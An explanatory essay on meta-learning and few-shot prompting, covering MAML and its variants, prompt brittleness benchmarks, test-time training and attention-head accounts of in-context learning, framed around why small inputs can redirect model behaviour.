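# Meta-learning and few-shot prompting: how small inputs produce large changes in AI behaviour, and what this means for safety

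## What do meta-learning and few-shot prompting have in common?

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train a system on many different problems so that it can learn a new one from very little data. In few-shot prompting, the user includes a few worked examples in a language model's prompt, and the model continues the pattern. The two come from different lines of research, but in both, a very small input can greatly change a system's behaviour.

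Suppose a program sorts an office's email into "urgent" and "can wait". Offices differ in what they consider urgent, since a law firm cares about court dates and a plumber about burst pipes. An ordinary program might need thousands of sorted messages from the plumber before it could sort his email well, whereas meta-learning aims to make five enough.

Such a program is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights. The loss measures how wrong the output is, so it goes up when the program files an email about a burst pipe under "can wait". In a gradient step, the training software works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in its direction. Activations are temporary values that the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they differ from one email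 to the next while the weights stay the same.

A language model's prompt is the text it is given, and its context window is the most text it can take in at once. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically fitted 10 to 100 worked examples, called "shots", into this window.

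### Two loops

In this field, a task is one problem with its own data and its own measure of error or reward. Sorting the plumber's mail and sorting the law firm's are separate tasks. An ordinary learner carries nothing from one to the other. Vilalta and Drissi point out in a survey of meta-learning that running such a learner again on the same data produces the same answer, however good or bad.

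Meta-learning adds a second level of learning. In the inner loop, the system adapts quickly to one task. In the outer loop, it trains slowly across many tasks, using each task as ordinary training uses a single example, and adjusts the inner loop's starting point so that the next adaptation goes better. For the mail program, the outer loop might cover several hundred offices. At each office, the program adapts to a few sorted emails and is then tested on others from the same office. The outer loop uses the test errors to correct the starting point.

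Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, write the aim like this:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}\big(g_\omega(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}})\big)\right]$$

Here $p(\mathcal{T})$ is the task distribution, which describes the tasks used in training and how often each appears. The function $g_\omega$ is the inner loop, which takes one task and returns an adapted system. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the loss on that task, and $\omega$ is everything the outer loop can set, such as the starting weights. The outer loop searches for the $\omega$ with the lowest average loss *after* adaptation. The formula does not reward good behaviour before adaptation, so a program trained this way could sort emails badly for every office until it had seen that office's five emails.

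The main designs differ in where the inner loop happens. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, in which it happens in the weights. The program receives the plumber's five sorted emails and updates its weights with one or a few gradient steps.

Putting the same five emails in a language model's prompt changes its activations, and therefore its output, but not its weights. This is called in-context learning. Removing the examples from the prompt restores the old behaviour.

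Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent by reward across many environments so that it learns quickly in a new one. Like few-shot prompting, its memory-based form leaves the weights unchanged during the inner loop, but the activations change in response to reward rather than text. For example, the program sorts an email, gets a point or no point, and carries that result in its memory to the next email. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) treats RL² as the first landmark of this memory-based family and MAML as the first of the gradient-based family. The families differ in where adaptation happens rather than in subject matter, since Finn and colleagues also applied MAML to reinforcement learning.

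The two also differ in origin, which matters more for safety than their difference in mechanism. Finn and colleagues wrote an objective specifically for fast adaptation. In their words, the method trains a model "to be easy to fine-tune", where fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in a very large body of text, without an objective for fast adaptation. That text sometimes contains small tasks repeated within one passage, such as a page of sums or a list of translations, and a model that uses the repetition predicts the rest of the passage better. MAML's designers therefore know which tasks they trained the system to adapt to, while no such list exists for next-word training.

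### "Learning to learn" before 2016

Psychologists used the phrase "learning to learn" before computer scientists did. Thomas's encyclopedia entry *Learning to Learn* uses it for the observation that earlier learning often makes later learning easier, and gives the psychologist Harry Harlow a central place in its history.

In 1949 Harlow gave monkeys 344 problems in a row. Each problem offered two new objects, one of which brought a reward, so the first choice was a guess and the second showed whether the monkey had learned from it. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the second choice was right 52% of the time on the first eight problems and over 90% of the time on the last 112. Harlow concluded that the monkeys had acquired "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem". Medin thought they might simply be carrying expectations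 of reward over from familiar objects to new ones, with no abstract skill involved. His review also describes a 1968 experiment by Riopelle and Moon in which monkeys that had practised only on new problems later did better on fresh ones than monkeys that had mostly repeated old problems, so varied practice seems to have helped even then.

In computing, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (Schmidhuber, 1987) applied an evolutionary search for programs to the search method itself. Schmidhuber's later history, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* (2020), is an interested party's account with many claims of priority, but the ideas it dates to the 1990s are recognisably the ones above. In a 1990 paper, he remarked that one network's activations could come to model another's weight changes. He also fed rewards into a network as inputs, reasoning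 that a network cannot learn to use a signal it never receives. In 1991 he published a slow network that learned to set the weights of a fast one. In 2001 his former student Sepp Hochreiter trained recurrent networks (networks with a running memory) to learn any quadratic function of two variables as the data came in.

Meanwhile, Thrun, at Carnegie Mellon University, had shown on an object-recognition problem that a learner generalises more accurately from less data when it has already learned related tasks. Thrun and Pratt (1998) then wrote the introduction to a volume on the field titled *Learning to Learn*.

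### Learning a task or recognising one

A doubt much like Medin's about the monkeys applies to language models. Suppose a model sees five of the plumber's sorted emails and then sorts the sixth correctly. It may have learned the plumber's rule from those five. Or it may have been trained on thousands of messages about burst pipes and already know many ways to sort them, so that the five emails only showed which one to use. One could test this with a rule that the training text is very unlikely to contain, such as putting an email in the blue folder if its subject line has an even number of letters. A model that sorts correctly by that rule has learned something from the prompt.

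Brown and colleagues used "meta-learning" for the whole two-loop structure and "in-context learning" for its inner loop. They chose these terms to leave open whether the model recognises a task it saw in training or learns a new skill from scratch. They described these as two ends of a spectrum and supposed that GPT-3's place on it varied with the task. Using a made-up word correctly after one definition seemed to them to be newly learned, but the ability to translate had to come from training, because a few dozen examples are not enough to teach a language.

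Later experiments suggest that few-shot prompting involves both task recognition and task learning. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested the two separately on a range of classification datasets with three families of models. Task recognition, which still works when the true labels in the examples are replaced, was enough for a fair score but did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning, the ability to learn a pairing of inputs and labels that was absent from training, appeared in larger models and kept improving with more examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two to different attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) and finds both kinds active in a single prompt.

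Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called "meta-learning". Huisman and colleagues define meta-learning by an explicit objective over a distribution of tasks, which next-word training lacks. Schmidhuber is stricter and reserves the term for systems that can rewrite their own learning procedure. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models now show behaviour that researchers used to engineer with special training schemes, and that it is hard to say how much of it is meta-learning without precise measures. I think the underlying distinction matters more for safety than the label.

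If a few examples only select a behaviour that the model already had before the prompt, developers could in principle find that behaviour and train it out. Inspecting the model beforehand would not reveal a behaviour that the examples teach for the first time.

### Sensitivity and brittleness

Sensitivity is how much behaviour changes for a given small change in input, examples or weights. If two extra examples raise the probability that the program marks a leaking tap as urgent from 10% to 80%, its sensitivity in this case is 35 percentage points per example. The unit matters because sensitivity per gradient step can't be inferred from sensitivity per example. Finn and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for how far a task's loss falls when the weights move slightly, and MAML is designed to produce high sensitivity of this kind.

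Sensitivity is useful when the change in input bears on the task, so the plumber's examples should change the sorting. Brittleness is a shift caused by a detail that should make no difference, such as whether a comma or a hash sign separates the examples. Which details should matter depends on the task. A hash sign would be relevant in an office that uses it to flag priority mail.

Small changes to a prompt's formatting can greatly change a language model's accuracy. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 different characters as the separator between examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to 29 percentage points for three small open models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o it was almost 46 points, from 79% with an "@" to 33% with a question mark. Most separators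 lowered GPT-4o's accuracy far less than the question mark did, and its average over all of them was 69%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

A low score can also result from the format of an answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compares four models on seven tasks under five styles of prompt, and attributes much of the difference in accuracy to whether the scoring software could read the answer. A program that writes "this one is urgent!" where the software expects a single letter has got the format wrong, but it may still have judged the email correctly.

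To put a number on brittleness, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, gave models the same questions in many wordings and split the variation in their results into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

$Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the wording. The first term is variation that comes from differences in difficulty between questions. The second term is variation within a single question as the wording changes, and its share of the total is the brittleness score. For example, a mail program that sorts half of all emails correctly has a brittleness of zero if it gets the same half right under every wording. With the same overall accuracy, its brittleness is one if it gets every email right under half the wordings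 and every email wrong under the rest.

Wording accounted for up to half of the variance for some models. Across six multiple-choice tests, the worst changes of each type lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 2.6 points, GPT-5 (with its reasoning set to a minimum) by 5.1, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B by 11.5. Typing errors and stray spaces caused much of the drop. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so their measure of brittleness probably includes some ordinary randomness. They are right that large commercial models are still brittle, but on average the smallest Llama model also lost about twice as much as the 70-billion-parameter one. Su and colleagues compared the same two sizes and did not find the larger model steadier.

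Brittleness makes a model unreliable and its test scores hard to trust. Useful sensitivity carries a different risk, because a model that adapts as intended can adapt to the wrong thing. For example, a mail program given five wrongly sorted emails may sort the sixth wrongly to match.

Small inputs can also change a system's behaviour for the worse, by accident or on purpose, which is a safety concern. Tests cover only some of the inputs a system will receive, so a system that behaves well in every test may be a few examples away from behaving badly. If the ability to adapt to small inputs grows with scale, larger models may be easier to misdirect.

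## How does MAML find weights that a small update can redirect?

MAML is the easiest system for seeing why a model that adapts well to right examples can adapt just as readily to wrong ones, because a reader can follow the whole calculation on paper. The method finds starting weights, which ordinary gradient steps then adapt, and adds nothing to the network itself.

### The algorithm

Finn and colleagues start with random weights, written $\theta$, and repeat a cycle of four steps:

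1. Sample a batch of tasks, for example four offices.
2. For each office $i$, take a trial gradient step on its few sorted emails, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move.
3. Measure the loss at $\theta_i'$ on fresh emails from the same office.
4. Change the starting weights so that these losses fall, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$, and throw the trial weights away.

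Steps 2 and 3 use different emails because a program could do well on the first few by memorising them. Step 4 is unusual because it uses the loss of the adapted weights $\theta'$ to correct the starting weights $\theta$. To do this, the training software has to work out how changing the starting weights would have changed the result of the trial step.

### The meta-gradient

Call the loss on the first few emails $\mathcal{L}_A$ and the loss on the fresh ones $\mathcal{L}_B$. A small change $\delta$ in the starting weights also changes the trial weights, partly because the step now begins somewhere else and partly because the gradient there is different. The two effects together move $\theta'$ by $(I - \alpha\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_A(\theta))\,\delta$. The chain rule then gives the slope of the final loss with respect to the starting weights, which is the meta-gradient:

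$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_B(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_A(\theta)\big)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(\theta')$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The Hessian, $\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_A$, is a square table of second derivatives. Each entry measures how the gradient for one weight changes when another weight changes.

The Hessian term accounts for how the initial weights $\theta$ affect the inner step itself, so the outer loop can move $\theta$ to where the next inner step will be longer or better aimed. Without this term, only $\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(\theta')$ would remain, and the outer loop would move $\theta$ in whatever direction would have helped the adapted model. Each inner step contributes its own Hessian factor, so the calculation requires a lot of compute when adaptation takes many steps.

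Finn and colleagues describe MAML as "maximizing the sensitivity of the loss functions of new tasks" to the parameters. A very small model shows how accurate this description is.

### A model with two weights

A simple example is the model $f(x) = u \cdot v \cdot x$, which has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and whose graph is a straight line of slope $uv$. Two tasks are equally common, one with correct slope $c = +1$ and the other with $c = -1$, and the loss on each is $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv - c)^2$. The weight $v$ starts at 0, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The model therefore starts by outputting 0 for every input, whatever $u$ is, and its loss on either task is 0.5.

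At $v = 0$, the gradient is 0 for $u$ and $-cu$ for $v$. One step therefore leaves $u$ unchanged and moves $v$ to $\alpha c u$, which makes the slope $\alpha u^2 c$. The table shows the result on the task with slope $+1$ for three values of $u$. The last column shows the result when the single example used for the step has the wrong sign.

| Starting $u$ | Loss before the step | Slope after a right label | Loss after a right label | Loss after a wrong label |
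|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 3.16 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.125 | 6.125 |

Ordinary training on both tasks at once cannot find the good value of $u$. The average loss of the two tasks is $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}$. When $v$ is 0, this does not depend on $u$, so training leaves $u$ at its starting value.

MAML does find such weights. At $u = 1$, the trial step takes the slope to $0.1c$, which is $0.9c$ short of the target. The gradient for $u$ at the adapted weights is $-0.09$. The Hessian entry that links $u$ and $v$ is $-c$ and contributes another $-0.09$, so the full meta-gradient in $u$ is $-0.18$. Because this is negative, increasing $u$ lowers the loss, and $u$ grows until $\alpha u^2 = 1$, at about 3.16. The two tasks' gradients for $v$ cancel, so $v$ stays at 0.

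MAML tunes the model's sensitivity to suit its step size and tasks rather than maximizing it. Above $u = 4.47$, the step overshoots so far that the model would do better without it, and the meta-gradient pushes $u$ back down.

Two other features of the example matter for safety. The models with $u = 1$ and $u = 3.16$ give identical answers to every question before adaptation, so a tester would have to apply an update to tell them apart by their outputs. The better model is also easier to misdirect. A wrong label takes it all the way to the wrong slope and quadruples its loss, but barely moves the model that wasn't meta-trained.

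This vulnerability depends on the training data, because MAML trains a model to respond to examples about as strongly as their reliability in training justified. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the labels in the trial steps had been wrong, while the fresh data used to measure the loss were correct. The average loss after adaptation would then be lowest at $\alpha u^2 = 1 - 2p$. With a tenth of the labels wrong, $u$ would settle at 2.83 and the model would move only 80% of the way towards any label. With half of them wrong, $u$ would shrink to 0 and the model would stop responding to labels.

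### Leaving out the second derivatives

Finn and colleagues also tried first-order MAML, which drops the Hessian term and uses only $\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(\theta')$. In the two-weight model, this gives $-0.09$ instead of $-0.18$, so the update moves $u$ in the right direction but only half as far.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, showed that something similar holds in general. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ the Hessians. When the step is small, the gradient at the adapted weights is about $g_B - \alpha H_B g_A$, and multiplying by $(I - \alpha H_A)$ gives

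$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_B(\theta') \approx g_B - \alpha H_B g_A - \alpha H_A g_B = g_B - \alpha\nabla(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The term $g_B$ moves the weights towards values that do well on all tasks before adaptation, as ordinary joint training would. The other term raises $g_A \cdot g_B$, the agreement between the gradients from two batches of the same task. When these gradients agree, a step on some of the plumber's emails also lowers the loss on his other emails. First-order MAML keeps one of the two Hessian products, so on average it keeps half of the agreement term. At $u = 1$, the approximation gives $-0.2$ and $-0.1$ for the two-weight model, close to the exact figures. Both values come entirely from the agreement term.

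Nichol and colleagues also introduced Reptile, which is simpler still. It trains on one task for several ordinary gradient steps, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and goes on to the next task. It needs no separate fresh data. With a single inner step, Reptile is the same as joint training, and the agreement term appears only from the second step onwards. In the two-weight model, one step from $u = 1$ leaves $u$ at 1, and a second step takes it to 1.009.

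Finn and colleagues suggested that leaving out second derivatives does so little harm partly because they may be close to zero in most cases in the type of network they used. This can't be the main reason, because if all the second derivatives were zero, the agreement term would vanish too, and first-order MAML would be the same as joint training. First-order MAML still benefits from curvature because it computes its gradient after the trial step.

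The shortcut works better in some designs than in others. *Stateless Neural Meta-Learning using Second-Order Gradients* (Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn, 2021) examines an older design in which a second network computes the weight updates. Its designers had ignored how each update affects the second network's later inputs. Restoring this second-order information and feeding in the raw gradients raised the design's accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points.

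### Waves, images and a running robot

In Finn and colleagues' 2017 regression experiment, each task was a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the network had to reconstruct the wave from a few points. Given five points, the MAML network had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one gradient step and 0.35 after ten. A network pretrained on all the waves together and fine-tuned on the same five points had errors of 2.41 after one step and 2.19 after ten. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the MAML network filled in the other half, so it had learned that the waves repeat.

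Pretraining on all the waves jointly fails here for much the same reason as in the two-weight model. Different waves require different outputs at the same input, so the network learns their average. Nichol and colleagues used a version of the problem in which the average wave is zero everywhere. Many settings of the weights produce a flat zero line, and nothing in joint training favours the ones that adapt well.

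MAML's starting point is also not simply the average of the solutions to individual tasks. Finn and colleagues trained 500 networks on one wave each, until every network's error was below 0.02, and averaged their weights. The best version of this average had an error of 2.91 after one step, worse than plain pretraining.

The image tests used five classes of picture that the network had never seen, so guessing would score 20%. On MiniImagenet, a collection of everyday photographs, MAML reached 48.70% with one labelled example per class and 63.11% with five. Fine-tuning an ordinary classifier gave 28.86% and 49.79%. First-order MAML, which drops the second derivatives, scored 48.07% and 63.15%. The margins of error were between 0.9 and 1.8 points, so there was no real difference between the two versions' scores, but the first-order version made the network's computation about a third faster.

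The most striking change in behaviour came from a simulated two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, which had to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. One gradient step raised its average return (the total reward for a run) from −50.69 to 293.19, and two more steps added only about 22. The first step was a single update, but it used 4,000 moves of experience, from 20 runs of 200 moves each.

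How well adaptation worked also depended on which numbers the step could change. Finn and colleagues tested a variant that adapted only a few extra inputs to the network and left the weights unchanged. It steered a point across a plane almost as well as MAML did, but it did not improve the running robot at all.

### Rapid learning or feature reuse

Meta-training may build features useful for every task, leaving the inner loop only to decide how to combine them. This would be a smaller change than "sensitivity" suggests, which is that a few gradient steps reorganise the network. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested the feature-reuse explanation by freezing parts of a MAML-trained image network during adaptation.

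They treated the last layer separately because, in these benchmarks, the first output may mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next, so something near the output has to change every time. They asked whether the earlier layers, which turn pixels into features, also change. The accuracies below are for MiniImagenet with five classes.

| What adapts to the new task | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
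|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Last layer only, after normal MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Last layer only, in training as well (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No weights at all (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Freezing everything except the last layer lowered accuracy by at most about two points. The earlier layers' features also hardly changed during adaptation. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their features before and after the update scored above 0.9, while the last layer's scored below 0.5. ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", did at least as well as MAML on the robot tasks. Its average return for running forwards or backwards was 363, compared with 170 for MAML.

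In NIL ("no inner loop"), Raghu and colleagues removed the network's last layer after training. The network compares a new picture's features with those of the labelled examples and takes a weighted vote of their labels. The examples still determine the answer, but without a gradient step.

The outer loop was still important, because good features came from training that allowed for adaptation. When Raghu and colleagues applied the same voting method to features from an ordinary classifier, accuracy with one example per class fell to 39.7%. Features from joint training on all the tasks gave 26.5%, worse than the 32.9% from a network with random weights.

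Feature reuse is strong evidence that MAML does not relearn a task from scratch, but much weaker evidence that its behaviour is insensitive to small updates. The two-weight model relies purely on feature reuse, since the inner loop leaves the feature $u$ fixed and adapts only the last layer $v$. Yet one step changes its output from zero to either of two opposite lines, so a small internal change can produce a large change in behaviour. Feature reuse does limit the range of new behaviour, because the inner loop can only draw on features that meta-training has already built.

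Raghu and colleagues noted that they had mainly used standard benchmarks, in which the new tasks closely resemble the old. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reviews a variant called BOIL, which freezes the last layer and adapts the earlier ones, the reverse of ANIL. BOIL did better than both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset, so reusing features may suit familiar tasks better than unfamiliar ones.

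In *Towards Understanding Generalization in Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, Guiroy, Verma and Pal (2019) found that adaptation moved the weights further from their starting point as meta-training went on. They treated all the weights as a single vector, so this is compatible with Raghu's result if most of the movement is in the last layer. They also found that accuracy on new tasks rose and fell with the agreement between the gradients of different tasks. In the two-weight model, those gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Real image tasks evidently share part of each update, so the two-weight model is an extreme case of redirection.

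### When adaptation makes a policy worse

MAML minimizes only the average loss after adaptation, so an update can worsen performance on some tasks as long as the average loss is low. In *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Deleu and Bengio (2018) looked for such cases using Finn and colleagues' set-up, in which the Half-Cheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant had to run at a given speed.

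One gradient step usually helped, but it significantly lowered the Half-Cheetah's returns at target speeds from 0.6 to 1.1 and the Ant's from 0.6 to 1.6. These speeds make up about a quarter of the Half-Cheetah's meta-training range of 0 to 2 and a third of the Ant's range of 0 to 3. Both policies performed worse outside their training ranges, but the update still helped by about the same amount.

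The harm occurred at the speeds where the starting policy already performed best. Deleu and Bengio think the policy had specialised in those speeds, so the update could only make it worse at them. Noise may also contribute, since a gradient estimated from about 20 runs is rarely zero even when the policy cannot improve. The two-weight model shows how sensitivity would magnify such noise. If the correct slope is 0 and the label is slightly off, a step from $u = 3.16$ produces a hundred times the loss of the same step from $u = 1$.

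Deleu and Bengio proposed a constraint on the outer loop. If $\Gamma_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the return before the update minus the return after it, then

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{T}}\big(\Pr(\Gamma_{\mathcal{T}} \le 0) \ge 1 - \beta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The constraint requires the chance that adaptation lowers the return to be at most $\beta$ on all but a small share $\delta$ of tasks. In early experiments, it did not significantly reduce the problem. The result concerns two simulated robots and one algorithm, but the gap in the objective that allows it is general. Good average performance after adaptation does not guarantee good performance on the task at hand, even when that task was in the training range.

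### Language models that update their weights as they read

By 2021, as Huisman and colleagues noted, newer methods had overtaken MAML on few-shot image benchmarks. But researchers have since returned to second-order meta-learning in language models, using it to prepare a model for *test-time training*, which updates the model with gradient steps on the input it is processing.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to use a long document without looking back at every earlier word. The model can look back directly over only about the last 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it predicts each next token, and after every thousand tokens it takes a gradient step on its prediction errors. A 128,000-token document therefore leads to about 128 updates, which compress what the model has read into its weights.

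The older approach, called dynamic evaluation, applies such updates to a model that nobody has prepared for them. Tandon and colleagues instead trained the starting weights $W_0$ on the loss that the model has *while* it updates:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{\ell_1(W_{n(1)}) + \ell_2(W_{n(2)}) + \dots + \ell_T(W_{n(T)})}{T}$$

$T$ is the length of the text, $\ell_t$ the error in predicting token $t$, $n(t)$ the number of updates made before that prediction, and $W_{n(t)}$ the weights at that point. Since the later weights depend on $W_0$ through the earlier gradient steps, the outer loop needs gradients of gradients, as MAML's does. Tandon and colleagues call MAML perhaps the most relevant earlier work on learning to learn. MAML's inner loop learns from a whole dataset at a time, so it needs a large collection of datasets, whereas their method treats every piece of text as a task.

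In a small test that separated the effect of meta-training from that of the updates, Tandon and colleagues removed the parts of a network that give it access to earlier tokens, so the updates were its only memory. The updates helped only slightly without meta-training, but with it the network predicted almost as well as one with access to the entire text. As with the sine waves, how much a gradient step helped depended heavily on the starting weights.

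Unlike MAML's objective, this one also rewards good behaviour before adaptation, which may matter for safety. The sum above includes the first thousand tokens, which the model reads with $W_0$ unchanged. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, predicted better than a standard model from the beginning of a text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because the starting weights need to suit only the next thousand tokens, and later updates adapt the model to the rest.

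The inner loop changes only some layers in the last quarter of the network, and a fixed layer next to each one protects knowledge from the original training. The attention layers, which look back over the text, also stay fixed because updating them had made the outer loop unstable.

At 128,000 tokens, the method processed its input 2.7 times faster than a standard model and predicted text slightly better. Training was 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most training. The method was also poor at exact recall, finding a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model. The updates keep a document's general meaning but lose details that seem irrelevant. All of these were base models with no instruction or safety training, so it remains unknown whether the updates made while reading a hostile document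 would also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a method that makes small corrections to a language model's existing layers as the model processes text. The paper proposes a different training signal for these corrections, taken from the model's internal representation of the next token.

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to MAML. Its model receives eight attempts by other language models at a problem. The inner loop trains a small set of added weights to predict those attempts, and the model then answers from the question alone. The outer loop differentiates through the inner updates, so that training on the attempts leads to a good final answer.

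On 2025 AIME problems where all eight attempts were wrong, the 4-billion-parameter version still solved 69.5%. (AIME is an American mathematics competition.) The best method that put the attempts in the prompt solved 32.9%. A model fine-tuned on the same problems, attempts and target solutions, but with the attempts in its prompt, solved 16.7%. These are the developers' own figures, and AIME 2025 was a favourable test. Averaged over ten benchmarks, their method did 4.5 points worse on problems with no correct attempt than the same base model did when it ignored the attempts and reasoned at length.

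Even so, a gradient step on wrong data did not make this model wrong in the same way as the two-weight model, which followed a wrong label completely because its outer loop had used only correct labels. Wu and colleagues had deliberately filled the training set with groups of mostly incorrect attempts, so the outer loop trained the model to draw something useful from them. Other researchers use a similar outer loop to train weights that resist harmful updates.

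## How do examples in a prompt change behaviour when the weights stay fixed?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for how a few examples in a prompt can change a language model's behaviour by changing only its activations: circuits that copy earlier patterns, compact internal summaries of the task, a hidden form of gradient descent, and Bayesian inference about what kind of text the prompt is. Which explanation is right matters for the earlier question of whether examples teach a model something new or only select behaviour it already had.

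### A prompt's path through a transformer

Take the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", which a capable model completes with "late". A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position:

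$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The term $m_\ell$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ comes from attention head $j$. Only attention heads move information between positions, so all information about the examples reaches the final colon through them.

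A head computes three vectors at each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the current position's query with the keys of earlier positions and returns a weighted average of their values:

$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

This weighting is called softmax. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and the positions whose keys best match the query get most of the total.

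The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. Without the two worked examples, that vector reflects only "early:", which could be followed by almost anything. With them, the attention heads add something to the vector that makes "late" likely. The four accounts are proposed explanations of what the heads add.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue a sequence such as A B … A with B. Two heads in different layers do this together. The first copies into each position a record of the preceding token. The second, the induction head, attends to a position whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of the token there. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier on a page, "Dursley" becomes more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. The circuit works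 for nearly any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference in loss was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss). In models of many sizes, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period as the rise.

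Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning. An induction head needs a head in an earlier layer, so one-layer models cannot form one, and they never gained much in-context learning. In the first experiment, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. In the second experiment, they removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did no removal tests on their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

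The new circuit also made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". After the induction heads formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" because it now predicted "Dursley". The two-weight model in the last section similarly followed a wrong label because it responds to whatever pattern the examples supply.

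Literal copying cannot complete the antonym prompt. The last token is a colon, and the earlier colons came before "cold" and "short", so an induction head would promote those two words, which are the right kind of word but wrong here. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in larger models the same heads match more loosely, completing A* B* … A with B when A* only resembles A and B* only resembles B. They found heads that do this in translation, where the matching words are in different languages, but could not show that looser matching accounts for most in-context learning in large models.

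There is now good evidence that few-shot prompting relies more on attention heads that carry function vectors, which are internal summaries of the task, than on induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 open models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters by replacing each head's output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy, but some of these heads also carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the main function-vector heads, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the main induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

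The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups measured different things. Induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads on the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token in all but the smallest models, so Olsson and colleagues' finding holds for the quantity they measured. It was a mistake to assume that this gap tracks few-shot accuracy. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, and the difference widened as models grew.

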